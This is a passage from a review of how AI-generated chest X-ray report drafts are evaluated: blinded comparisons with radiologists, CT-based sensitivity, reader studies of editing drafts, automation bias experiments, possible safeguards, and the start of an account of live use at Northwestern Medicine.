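A hospital that wants to use generated reports needs to know whether radiologists would accept them. In a blinded comparison, researchers collect X-rays that radiologists have already reported in routine work, have a model write another report on each, and hide who wrote each report. Other radiologists then judge the reports while viewing the X-ray. Automatic scoring uses the original radiologist's report as the correct answer, but in a blinded comparison the raters judge that report too and can find errors in it.

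### RADPEER and clinical acceptability

The American College of Radiology developed RADPEER so that radiologists could check one another's work. A second radiologist interprets the image and scores the first radiologist's report.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The rater agrees with the report |
| 2 | The rater disagrees, but the miss is understandable |
| 3 | The rater disagrees, and the miss is unacceptable |

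Scores of 2 and 3 also get an "a" if the error is unlikely to matter clinically or a "b" if it is likely to. Missing a faint tumour hidden behind a rib might be a 2b. Leaving the collapsed lung out of the 72-year-old woman's draft report would be a 3b if the collapse was obvious on the X-ray.

Clinical acceptability is a judgement of whether a radiologist could use the report. It is usually rated on a scale with several steps, from unsafe even after editing to ready to sign, and researchers then choose which ratings count as acceptable. A standard threshold accepts reports that need at most minor edits, and a strict one accepts only reports that need none. The choice of threshold can change whether the AI's reports or the radiologists' reports are accepted more often.

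### Five models in a Korean emergency department

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, studied 478 adults who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms between January 2022 and April 2025. Each had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. In 2025, the researchers had five medical models write reports from the X-rays: AIRead v0.2.5 from the Korean company Soombit.ai, Alibaba's Lingshu-7B, Microsoft's MAIRA-2, Google's MedGemma-4B and Harvard's MedVersa.

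Three thoracic radiologists rated all six reports on each patient, which gives 1,434 ratings per author. The percentages in the table are shares of these ratings.

| Author | Unacceptable significant miss (3b) | Any significant miss (2b or 3b) | Acceptable with at most minor edits | Acceptable as written | Unsupported statements | Median length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 20.3% | 84.5% | 58.2% | 0.3% | 10 |
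| Radiologists | 13.9% | 30.3% | 74.3% | 43.5% | 0.1% | 5 |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 27.9% | 71.4% | 42.9% | 5.4% | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 36.8% | 65.6% | 37.3% | 17.4% | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 38.4% | 63.7% | 39.7% | 12.3% | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 57.1% | 41.1% | 25.3% | 11.0% | 32 |

AIRead did better than the radiologists on both scales, and the other four models mostly did worse. Lim and colleagues call unsupported statements hallucinations, but they count only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier scan or a measurement in centimetres. False findings count against a report in the other columns, so AIRead's 0.3% for unsupported statements doesn't measure how often it reported disease that was absent. It reported a lung opacity (an area of whiter lung, as in pneumonia) in 65 of the 221 patients whose CT showed none.

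The conditions also put some models at a greater disadvantage than others. MAIRA-2 can use earlier scans, side views and the reason for the examination, but it received none of these. MedGemma received only the instruction "Describe this X-ray", which may explain why it wrote 275 words when the radiologists wrote five.

Lim and colleagues (2025) disclosed in the preprint that two of the study's senior authors own shares in Soombit.ai, which makes the winning model, AIRead. Saehoon Kim is the company's chief technical officer, and Hyungjin Kim is its medical director. Woo Hyeon Lim, who has no ties to the company, controlled the data and did the analysis. But all three raters, including Lim, were co-authors. AIRead v0.2.5 is for research only, and no regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

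The human reports came from routine work, and residents wrote about three quarters of them. From March 2024, qualified radiologists covered the emergency shifts on top of their usual duties because junior doctors were on strike nationwide. The raters found unacceptable significant misses in 13.3% of ratings of the residents' reports and 15.8% of ratings of the qualified radiologists' reports, and AIRead did better in both periods. So inexperience can't explain its lead, though overwork may explain part of it. But some of the radiologists may have seen the CT before they signed their reports, which would have helped them.

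The raters also often disagreed with one another. The agreement figures in the supplement to the paper by Lim and colleagues imply that all three raters gave a 3b to the same AIRead report for at most three patients, and to the same radiologist's report for at most 21. AIRead still does better by this count, but most of the serious errors in the table were considered serious by only one or two of the raters.

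### Whether the raters were really blind

Removing names doesn't blind raters to a report's source if the reports look different. A rater in Seoul can guess that a Korean colleague didn't write a 275-word report on one X-ray. AIRead's ten-word reports were much closer to the local style, probably because it was trained on about 14 million X-rays with reports, many from 11 large Korean hospitals.

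*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* tested whether evaluators could tell generated reports from the originals by their language alone. They found this difficult with Janus-Pro-CXR, a model adapted to chest X-rays, but easy with the original Janus-Pro and with ChatGPT 4o. The two recognisable models also got much lower quality scores, 1.57 and 1.70 against 3.22 for Janus-Pro-CXR. Their reports may have been worse, but raters may also judge a report more harshly when they recognise a machine's style. Blinding probably works best for models that have learned to write like local radiologists.

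### How an acceptable report can miss disease

Lim and colleagues checked the reports against CT scans, so the reference standard did not depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. They used software to extract the findings from each report and compared these with what radiologists saw on the CT. The table shows the reports' sensitivity for each finding.

| Finding on CT | Patients | Radiologists | AIRead | Other four models |
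|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 60.7% | 77.8% | 16.3–76.7% |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 43.1% | 68.3% | 21.3–71.8% |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 20.5% | 36.6% | 0.9–26.8% |
| Emphysema | 84 | 6.0% | 15.5% | 2.4–20.2% |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 21.3% | 86.7% | 69.3–86.7% |
| Pneumothorax | 9 | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0–55.6% |
| Miliary nodules | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raters accepted 84.5% of AIRead's reports with at most minor edits, yet AIRead missed nearly two thirds of the nodules and masses. The main reason is that the raters judged the reports against the X-ray, which does not show every abnormality. For example, an X-ray may not show miliary nodules, which are tiny spots scattered through both lungs. A rater who cannot see a nodule on the X-ray will accept a report that leaves it out. One 66-year-old woman with fever had an X-ray that every reader considered normal, but her CT showed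 signs of an atypical pneumonia. In the whole group, 156 X-rays but only 78 CT scans appeared normal, so at least 78 patients had an apparently normal X-ray and an abnormality on CT.

Raters also accepted some reports in which they had noticed an important error. They recorded a clinically significant miss in 291 ratings of AIRead's reports but judged the report unacceptable or in need of major revision in only 222. In at least 69 ratings, therefore, a rater recorded a significant miss and still accepted the report with minor edits or none. The same calculation gives at least 66 such ratings for the radiologists' reports. This is understandable, because adding one missing finding to a ten-word report takes a few seconds, but the omission becomes dangerous if nobody corrects it.

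A low sensitivity can also reflect what radiologists choose to write. They mentioned an enlarged heart in only 21% of the patients who had one on CT, but a radiologist writing a five-word report on a patient with a fever may deliberately leave out a slightly enlarged heart. The models mentioned enlarged hearts far more often, but they also reported them in many patients who did not have one. AIRead's specificity for this finding was 77.9%, compared with 98.3% for the radiologists. MedGemma had one of the highest sensitivities for lung opacity, but its specificity was 47.5%, so it reported an opacity in more than half of the patients without one.

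### Earlier models from the same company

The other large comparisons also tested Soombit.ai's technology. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025) tested a model that the supplement to Lim's study describes as an early form of AIRead. It had trained on 8.8 million X-rays with reports from 42 hospitals. Four radiologists rated reports written for 2,145 X-rays by the model, by radiologists and by OpenAI's GPT-4V from 2023, giving 8,580 ratings for each of the three sources.

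Raters accepted a report only if they were willing to sign it unchanged, which is a strict threshold. They accepted 70.5% of the model's reports, 73.3% of the radiologists' and 29.6% of GPT-4V's. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reports that missed findings were slightly more common in the model's reports than in the radiologists', at 18.5% against 17.8%.

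The model's sensitivity for pneumothorax was 95.3%, well above the 77.8% for the later version in Lim's study. But Hong and colleagues used radiologists' readings of the same X-rays as the reference. A collapsed lung too small to see on the X-ray could not count as a miss, whereas it could with CT as the reference. Lim's figure is also based on only nine patients.

Hwang and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published a third comparison in September 2025, described in AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*. They tested version 1.0.0.3 of Soombit.ai's KARA-CXR model. According to ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), the X-rays came from 1,539 people in intensive care, an emergency department, health checkups and a public outpatient collection, but the comparison with radiologists excluded the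 intensive care X-rays. With minor edits allowed, seven thoracic radiologists accepted 88.4% of the model's reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports. With no edits allowed, they accepted a clearly lower share of the model's reports than of the radiologists'.

The table compares the three studies at the strict threshold.

| Study | Model's reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 70.5% | 73.3% |
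| Hwang and colleagues | 66.8% | 75.7% |
| Lim and colleagues | 58.2% | 43.5% |

In Lim's study, the newest, AIRead beat the radiologists with a lower score than related models had when they lost in earlier studies. The patients and raters differed, and Lim's cases were probably harder or the raters stricter, which would lower the scores of both the model and the radiologists. The model may also have improved, since its score fell much less than the radiologists' did. But the result depends heavily on the low marks given to one busy department's very short reports, so AIRead would probably not have the same lead at a hospital where radiologists write more detailed reports.

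Hwang and colleagues also measured how well the reports identified X-rays with an abnormality that needed attention. The model's sensitivity was 81.2%, compared with 59.4% for the radiologists, and its specificity was 81.0%, compared with 93.6%. If 100 of 1,000 patients had such an abnormality, the model would find about 81 and raise about 171 false alarms, while the radiologists would find about 59 and raise about 58 false alarms. In a survey, most of the raters said the model's reports were not yet reliable enough to replace radiologists' reports.

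### Choosing between two reports

In *Collaboration between clinicians and vision–language models in radiology report generation*, Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested their model Flamingo-CXR, a Google system that first appeared in 2023. Raters saw an X-ray with two reports in random order, one by the model and one by a clinician, and could prefer either or call them equivalent.

At least half of the panel considered the model's report equivalent to or better than the radiologist's for 77.7% of X-rays from inpatients and outpatients in India, and for 56.1% of X-rays from intensive care in the United States. The share rose to 94% for Indian X-rays without any relevant abnormality, which suggests that a workload of mostly normal X-rays would make the model look better than it is.

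These figures, including the 77.7%, count ties and evenly split panels in the model's favour, so they are not win rates. The counting method makes a large difference. In an earlier round of ratings, reported in the preprint by Tanno and colleagues (2023), at least one of two raters considered the model's report equivalent or better in more than 60% of the American cases. When each rater's judgement was counted separately, the figure was 43%. In a test without ties, raters preferred reports by Med-PaLM M, an older Google model, to the originals in 40.5% of cases, according to *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*.

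Tanno and colleagues also had radiologists look for errors in both reports. The results for the Indian cases were as follows.

| Clinically significant errors in | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Both reports | 24.8% |
| Only the model's report | 22.8% |
| Only the human report | 14.0% |
| Neither report | 38.4% |

Of the model's reports, 47.6% contained a significant error, compared with 38.8% of the radiologists' reports. Both reports had a significant error in 24.8% of cases, more than the roughly 18% expected if the errors were unrelated, which suggests that some X-rays are hard for both the model and radiologists. But in more than a third of cases only one of the two reports had a significant error, so carefully comparing them could catch many mistakes.

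The measured human error rate may be too high, because the clinicians who wrote the original reports had earlier scans and the patient's history, while the raters in the preprint saw only a single frontal X-ray. The raters could therefore mistake a correct phrase such as "smaller than on the previous X-ray" for an error. In the preprint, references to earlier scans or other views counted as incorrect findings.

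### Human and AI errors compared

A count of errors gives a missed tumour the same weight as a clumsy description of severity. In *A Clinically-Informed Framework for Evaluating Vision-Language Models in Radiology Report Generation*, Guan, Hou and colleagues (2024) therefore defined 12 types of error and worked with physicians to label each as low, medium or high risk. They applied these labels to reports by DeepSeek VL2, CXR-LLaVA and CheXagent on 685 cases from MIMIC-CXR. They combined the types and risks into a score called CREST, so a report with one dangerous omission can score worse than one with several harmless errors.

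*ReXErr* (2024) describes a simpler list by Yu and colleagues, with six types of error: false findings, omissions, wrong locations, wrong severity, comparisons that are not in the reference report, and missing comparisons. The list has no risk levels, but it is enough to sort the errors in the blinded studies.

Both radiologists' and models' reports contain false findings and omissions. In Lim's study, Lingshu described a breathing tube in a woman who had none and missed a large collapsed lung in a 26-year-old man. In a case shown in AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study*, the model tested by Hong and colleagues found a broken collarbone that the radiologist had missed. But the model's report also suggested a collapsed lung, which none of the three radiologists who set the reference saw, and mentioned a CT scan that the model had never received. In Tanno's preprint,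 the radiologists' false findings were often closer calls, such as describing a heart of borderline size as enlarged.

In the preprint, raters most often criticised the model's reports for wrong findings and wrong locations, and the human reports for wrong findings and wrong severity. The model also had trouble counting, for example when distinguishing pacemakers with one lead from those with two. Doctors often disagree about whether fluid is mild or moderate, and the difference may not change treatment, but reporting a finding on the wrong side can lead a doctor to treat the wrong lung.

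AI models invent comparisons with earlier scans more often than radiologists do. Lingshu and MAIRA-2 both described changes from scans they had never received. For the 26-year-old with the collapsed lung, MedVersa invented a statement about communication with a physician. In a signed report, such a statement could make colleagues believe that someone had already telephoned a physician about an urgent finding.

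### Fluent text, rare diseases and effects on patients

Raters may reward a well-written report even when its content is no better. Lim's results are partly reassuring, because the raters gave MedVersa and Lingshu the highest marks for clear language but still found many serious misses in their reports. But the language marks are unreliable. The three raters agreed about clarity slightly less often than chance would predict, and one consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists.

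An effect of style is more plausible in Hong's results. Raters were slightly more willing to sign the radiologists' reports, yet they ranked the model's report first in 60.0% of ratings. They may have valued extra detail or liked the wording. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving raters the same findings in several styles. Jeong and colleagues varied the style of reference reports in this way to test automatic scores.

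Measuring how well AI detects rare conditions requires far more patients than these studies had. Lim's study included nine patients with a pneumothorax (collapsed lung), seven with an aortic aneurysm and one with free air in the abdomen, which can mean a perforated bowel. AIRead found seven of the nine collapsed lungs, but the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 40% to 97%. To measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 140 patients with a collapsed lung. At the rate seen in this emergency department, they would have to include more than 7,000 patients who had both an X-ray and a CT.

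No doctor in these comparisons treated a patient on the basis of a generated report. A rating of 3b is a radiologist's prediction that an error would matter, but the error's actual effect would depend on what else the treating doctor knew. Every patient in Lim's study had a CT on the same day, so a doctor could have found a missed effusion within hours. The same omission could do more harm in a clinic without a CT scanner, where the X-ray report might be the only one the doctor gets. Comparisons of finished reports also don't test the models the way most hospitals would use them, with a radiologist correcting the text first. Soombit.ai's AIRead has been tested as a drafting aid in this way, according to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*.

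## Reading experiments in which radiologists edit AI drafts

Reader studies can show what happens when radiologists edit a draft, which is the step where it saves time or causes harm.

### Order effects and washout periods

Some radiologists work twice as fast as others, so most of these experiments compare each radiologist with themselves. In a crossover design, every reader works both with and without drafts, often on the same scans. Even without AI, a second reading differs from the first because readers may remember the cases and have had practice with the task. A washout period, usually several weeks between the two readings, lets memory of the cases fade but does not remove the effect of practice.

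Suppose drafts save *d* seconds per X-ray and practice saves *p* seconds in the second session. If everyone starts without drafts, the measured saving is *d* + *p*. If everyone starts with drafts, it is *d* − *p*. When half the readers follow each order, the practice effect cancels out:

$$\frac{(d + p) + (d - p)}{2} = d$$

If drafts save 8 seconds and practice saves another 6, an experiment in which radiologists always work without drafts first would measure a saving of 14 seconds. Balancing the order would give the correct figure if practice helps equally in both orders.

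### The AIRead reader study

Eun Kyoung Hong of Mass General Brigham, who led one of the blinded comparisons, also led a reader study of AIRead that the journal *Radiology* published in March 2025. Five radiologists wrote reports on 758 chest X-rays, first without AIRead's drafts and then with them, according to AuntMinnie. The X-rays came from PadChest, a public collection, according to Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports*. Mean reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Two thoracic radiologists rated the reports' quality, and the median score stayed at 4.5 out of 5.

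The researchers checked accuracy on 258 of the X-rays. The table combines figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *Study: Generative AI Model Reduces CXR Reading Time by 42 Percent*.

| Measure | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, widened mediastinum | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Sensitivity, pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Sensitivity, consolidation | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Sensitivity, lung opacity | 28.8% | 51.3% |
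| Range of the five readers, sensitivity | 54.2–80.7% | 71.1–80.8% |
| Range of the five readers, specificity | 84.9–93.4% | 85.2–87.3% |

The last two rows show that the drafts made the readers more alike. The least sensitive reader's sensitivity rose by at least 17 percentage points. But the reader whose specificity was 93.4% without drafts reached at most 87.3% with them, so this reader's false alarm rate rose from 6.6% to at least 12.7%. The drafts seem to have helped the weakest readers find disease and made the most cautious one report more disease that was not there.

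Sensitivity for lung nodules, by contrast, was lower for AI (80%) than for unaided radiologists (86.7%). It is unclear from Diagnostic Imaging's wording whether the 80% is for assisted readers or for the software alone. AIRead's unedited reports were also weak on nodules in the comparison by Lim and colleagues.

A draft can change a diagnosis. On one X-ray, three of the five readers reported a nodule when they worked without a draft. The draft described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. With the draft, four readers used its term and only one still mentioned a nodule. This spared the patient an unnecessary follow-up scan if the draft was right, but if it was wrong, it led radiologists to drop a finding they had made on their own.

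The unaided session came first, so some of the 14 seconds may be due to practice. The model received no earlier X-rays. The research team included employees of Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, and the corresponding author was one of them, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

### Why acceptance rose over time

A second study led by Hong, published in the *Journal of the American College of Radiology* in September 2025, followed five radiologists as they got used to drafts. KARA-CXR, a research model, wrote the drafts for 756 public chest X-rays. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, mean reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start of the experiment to 19.3 seconds at the end. These figures don't compare reading with and without drafts, so practice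 may explain the whole drop. If practice saved as much time in the AIRead study, it would account for nearly half of the 14 seconds saved there. The two studies may also share data, since they have the same lead author, the same number of readers and almost the same number of X-rays.

Over the same period, the share of drafts that the radiologists accepted unchanged rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have started checking less carefully. The acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. Suppose, for example, that 600 of 1,000 drafts are sound and 400 contain an error.

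| Drafts accepted unchanged | At the start | At the end, if readers learned | At the end, if readers checked less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound drafts (600) | 510 | 566 | 510 |
| Faulty drafts (400) | 36 | 36 | 92 |
| Total | 546 | 602 | 602 |

The total rises by the same amount in both cases, but in the last column the number of faulty reports that go out unchanged more than doubles. The shorter reading time does not distinguish the two cases, because readers would speed up in both. One harmless explanation is that readers stopped rewriting correct sentences that were not in their own style.

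Hong and colleagues say that the radiologists' greater willingness to accept drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and that the time savings may not yet matter in practice. The radiologists still discriminated somewhat, accepting 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. To find out whether scrutiny declined, researchers would have to plant known errors in some drafts at the start and end of the experiment and compare how many the radiologists corrected.

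### A new worklist and a drafting tool at once

The largest time savings come from Changi General Hospital in Singapore. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first reported them in routine work between November 2023 and January 2024, without AI and in order of arrival. After a four-week washout, they reported the same X-rays from a list that put urgent cases first, and they had to use an AI drafting tool. The median time per report fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays in the "normal" category, it fell to 12 seconds.

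The tool, Lunit INSIGHT CXR 3.1.5.0, looked for ten findings and was not a vision-language model. The radiologist accepted or rejected each finding, and a second program, Augmento 1.4.6, then put the accepted ones into a template. The results may not carry over to free-text drafts, which take longer to read and can contain many more kinds of error.

All eight radiologists worked without AI first, so any effect of practice or memory would have favored the AI. They also had a month to get used to the tool before the second session. The comparison of times is rough because they were recorded with different software in the two sessions, and the unaided times appear to be in whole minutes.

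The second problem is that the hospital introduced AI drafts and reordered the reading list at the same time. Mean turnaround time, which Sridharan and colleagues measured from the start of the reporting session to the finished report, fell from 876 to 82 minutes. Reordering a list mainly shortens the wait for urgent patients by lengthening it for others, but turnaround for normal X-rays also fell by about 90%. Faster reporting does not seem to explain the fall either. Each radiologist had about 132 X-rays. If they read these without a break, saving 1.5 minutes on each would shorten the average turnaround by about 100 minutes, because the average X-ray has half the queue ahead of it, whereas the actual reduction was 794 minutes.

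A mean of 876 minutes is more than 14 hours, longer than a normal shift, so the measured time probably included breaks or nights in the first session. Sridharan and colleagues warn against treating their measure as the time a patient waits. To separate the causes, they suggest an experiment in which some radiologists get only the new list, some only the drafting tool, some both and some neither.

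The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 46.7% of cases and added one that it had missed in 3.1%. Sridharan and colleagues take this as evidence that the radiologists stayed vigilant. The removals show that they checked the findings they were shown. The low rate of additions is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the software missed little or that the radiologists stopped looking for what it had missed. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

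### Experiments with a balanced order or random assignment

In a Munich study by Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists each reported 50 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR with and without RaDialog, a medical vision-language model. The study balanced the order of the two conditions but had no formal washout period between them. RaDialog suggested the next few words as the radiologist typed, rather than writing a full draft, and the radiologist pressed Tab to accept them.

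| Radiologist | Suggestions accepted | Writing time without AI | Writing time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 72 s | 52 s |
| 2 | 66% | 143 s | 127 s |
| 3 | 41% | 134 s | 147 s |

The average time saving was only 7.8%, and chance could explain it (*p* = 0.08). Radiologist 3 was slower with the tool but still gave it 4 out of 5 for improving writing speed, so radiologists' impressions are not a reliable measure of time saved.

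Pellegrini and colleagues also report that the tool reduced the time spent on complex reports by 18% and increased it by 13% on simple ones. However, they classified reports as complex or simple by how long the radiologist had taken without AI, so this pattern would appear even if the tool had no effect. A report that took unusually long once, perhaps because of a distraction, will tend to take less time on another occasion, and an unusually quick one will tend to take longer.

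*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (May 2026) reports the best-designed experiment so far, from three Chinese hospitals. The researchers randomly assigned 20 junior radiologists to work with or without drafts from Janus-Pro-CXR. For each of 296 new patients, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised both before the hospital released a final version. Nobody reported the same X-ray twice, so memory could not affect the result.

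The radiologists with drafts took 120.6 seconds on average, against 147.6 for the others. This 18% saving is much smaller than in the AIRead study and close to the 15.5% that Physics World reports from routine use at Northwestern. Mean quality was 4.36 out of 5 with drafts and 4.12 without. In direct comparisons, most of the five expert judges preferred the assisted report for 54.3% of patients (95% interval about 49% to 60%), so the advantage was small at best. The model's unedited drafts were preferred to the junior radiologists' own reports for only 30.4% of patients. A draft can evidently save time even when it is worse than the report the radiologist could have written alone.

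Each group had only ten radiologists, so a few fast or careful ones could have created part of the difference. The statistical tests compared 296 pairs of reports without accounting for differences between individual radiologists, so the results are less certain than they look.

Radiologists also diagnosed pneumonia more often with the drafts, in 52.4% of patients compared with 36.1% without them, a difference of about 48 patients. The researchers suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident, so they gave a definite diagnosis instead of calling the disease "possible". But the researchers had no CT scans or later diagnoses to show who really had pneumonia. The extra cases could be infections that radiologists missed without the drafts, or false findings that they took over from the drafts. The researchers also did not follow the patients to see whether their treatment or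 health changed.

### CT drafts with planted errors

A direct test of over-reliance needs drafts with known errors. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, used such drafts in a pilot with one qualified radiologist, two residents and 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the original radiologists' reports, not from the scans, and added one to three errors to half of them. Each reader reported every scan once, ten with a draft and ten with a standard template that described a normal chest. Readers therefore couldn't remember a scan from an earlier reading, but the two groups of ten scans had to be equally difficult, so the researchers matched them by age, sex and number of findings.

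With AI drafts, the median time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, although one reader's mean time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the final reports. The average was 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 without, which corresponds to eight errors in 30 reports and 11 in 29.

Acosta and colleagues conclude that drafts may save time without reducing accuracy, even when they contain errors. The study is too small to support this. If the errors were independent of one another, the result is compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with drafts to 75% more, so even a large increase could have gone unnoticed. By comparison, the company study of Aidoc's First Read drafting system covered more than 20,000 cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI*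 (2026).

The pilot also does not report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected. Its software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which probably made false findings easier to catch. Omitted findings had no highlight, because the draft contained only the usual sentence describing the structure as normal. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a2z Radiology AI.

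### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent text could strengthen this bias by sounding more certain than the model's output justifies, but it found no study that tested this directly. The evidence on how experience affects automation bias comes from studies of simpler advice, such as a category or a mark on the image.

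The clearest figures come from an experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, which the Radiological Society of North America announced in May 2023 (RSNA, 2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
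|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did better, but even the most experienced group gave more wrong ratings than right ones when the suggestion was wrong. Both columns show readers with advice, so the gap between them combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones, and is larger than the harm alone.

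Newer experiments are small. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which had at least one false alarm from the software. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without knowing that the researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists often followed the wrong ratings. The study had only two readers at each level of experience, too few to show much about whether experienced radiologists are less likely to do this.

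The kind of error may matter as much as the reader's experience. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, false AI suggestions changed how radiologists searched the image, while true ones did not. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that the radiologists handled false alarms well, but warns that a wrong "clean" result may suppress the normal search and lead to missed cancers. Researchers in another mammography study, covered in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, recommended that companies focus on reducing missed findings, since readers may dismiss false alarms.

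Omissions in a draft report are likely to be dangerous for the same reason. In the invented draft for the 72-year-old woman, the false effusion gives the radiologist a finding to look for and reject, but "No pneumothorax" doesn't prompt a check because the radiologist would write it for most patients.

Radiologists can find many errors when that is their only task. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists searched generated reports for mistakes without knowing where the researchers had planted them. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per report in those with five to seven planted errors, and almost none in those without any. In routine work they would have less time and would not expect an error every few lines.

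As models improve, radiologists may come to trust them more and catch fewer of their errors. In a hypothetical example, a model omits an important finding in 10% of drafts and the radiologist catches 70% of these omissions, so 3% of final reports still contain one. A newer model omits findings in only 4% of drafts, but the radiologist trusts it more and catches only 20% of the omissions, which leaves them in 3.2% of final reports. The final reports are no safer, even though the drafts are better. No experiment has yet measured how the catch rate changes as drafts improve.

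### Safeguards

One possible safeguard is for radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports an experiment in which participants, some of them students, interpreted X-rays before seeing a heatmap and the AI's yes/no decision. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points.

| Participants | AI correct | AI wrong |
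|---|---|---|
| All | +13.4 | −4.8 |
| Students | +13.0 | −9.6 |

Reading first did not prevent automation bias, since some participants abandoned correct answers. The losses look far smaller than those in Dratsch's experiment, but the tasks and readers were different, so the order of reading may not be the reason. The reading-first experiment also had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer from the start. If radiologists have to write down their findings before the draft appears, they lose much of the time the draft saves. A short note of the main findings might be a compromise, but it needs testing.

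Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tested the layout of the report by tracking the eyes of eight readers who used free text, a structured form, or a structured form that AI had already filled in. Murphy reports in *Combining structured reporting with AI drastically reduces turnaround times* that the structured form directed readers' attention towards the image, especially among inexperienced readers, and that the AI-filled form improved accuracy. EMJ's *AI Tools Can Improve Accuracy in Radiograph Reporting* reports that six readers had little trust in the AI, which may have kept them alert. The results also show that a form can speed up reporting without AI, so when experiments compare AI drafts with free text, a simple template might have saved some of the time attributed to the AI.

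Explanations and warnings have been less successful. In an earlier experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the improvement was not statistically significant. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after the researchers told them the system was unreliable.

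Showing the AI's uncertainty for each case could be more useful than a general warning, because radiologists would know which cases to check more carefully. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% for a mammography system that does this, but that figure does not show whether radiologists rejected more of the system's wrong suggestions. A hospital could test this by planting errors, including omissions, in drafts for old cases and counting how many its radiologists correct with and without the uncertainty display.

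## Draft reporting in hospitals and what regulators have allowed

Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, have used AI drafts to write reports that other doctors then acted on, unlike in a reader study, where no patient's care depends on the report. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) studied this between November 15, 2023 and April 24, 2024, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. As far as they know, it was the first published evaluation of AI drafts in live clinical use.

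### X-rays at Northwestern

Northwestern built the model itself and trained it on its own X-rays and reports. The vision encoder has 86 million parameters and the language model has 125 million, for a combined size about a twentieth that of MedGemma-4B. Software arranges the images in one square picture, with the current X-rays on the right and those from one earlier examination on the left, so the model can compare them when it writes "unchanged". The model also receives the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, which probably helps it imitate that radiologist's style. It covers X-rays of every part of the body, whereas most research is limited to the chest.

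The model usually wrote a draft in about three seconds, which was then available as a template in the radiologists' ordinary reporting software. They could select and edit the draft or report in their usual way. Only some radiologists had access, because Northwestern was introducing the tool one location and department at a time.

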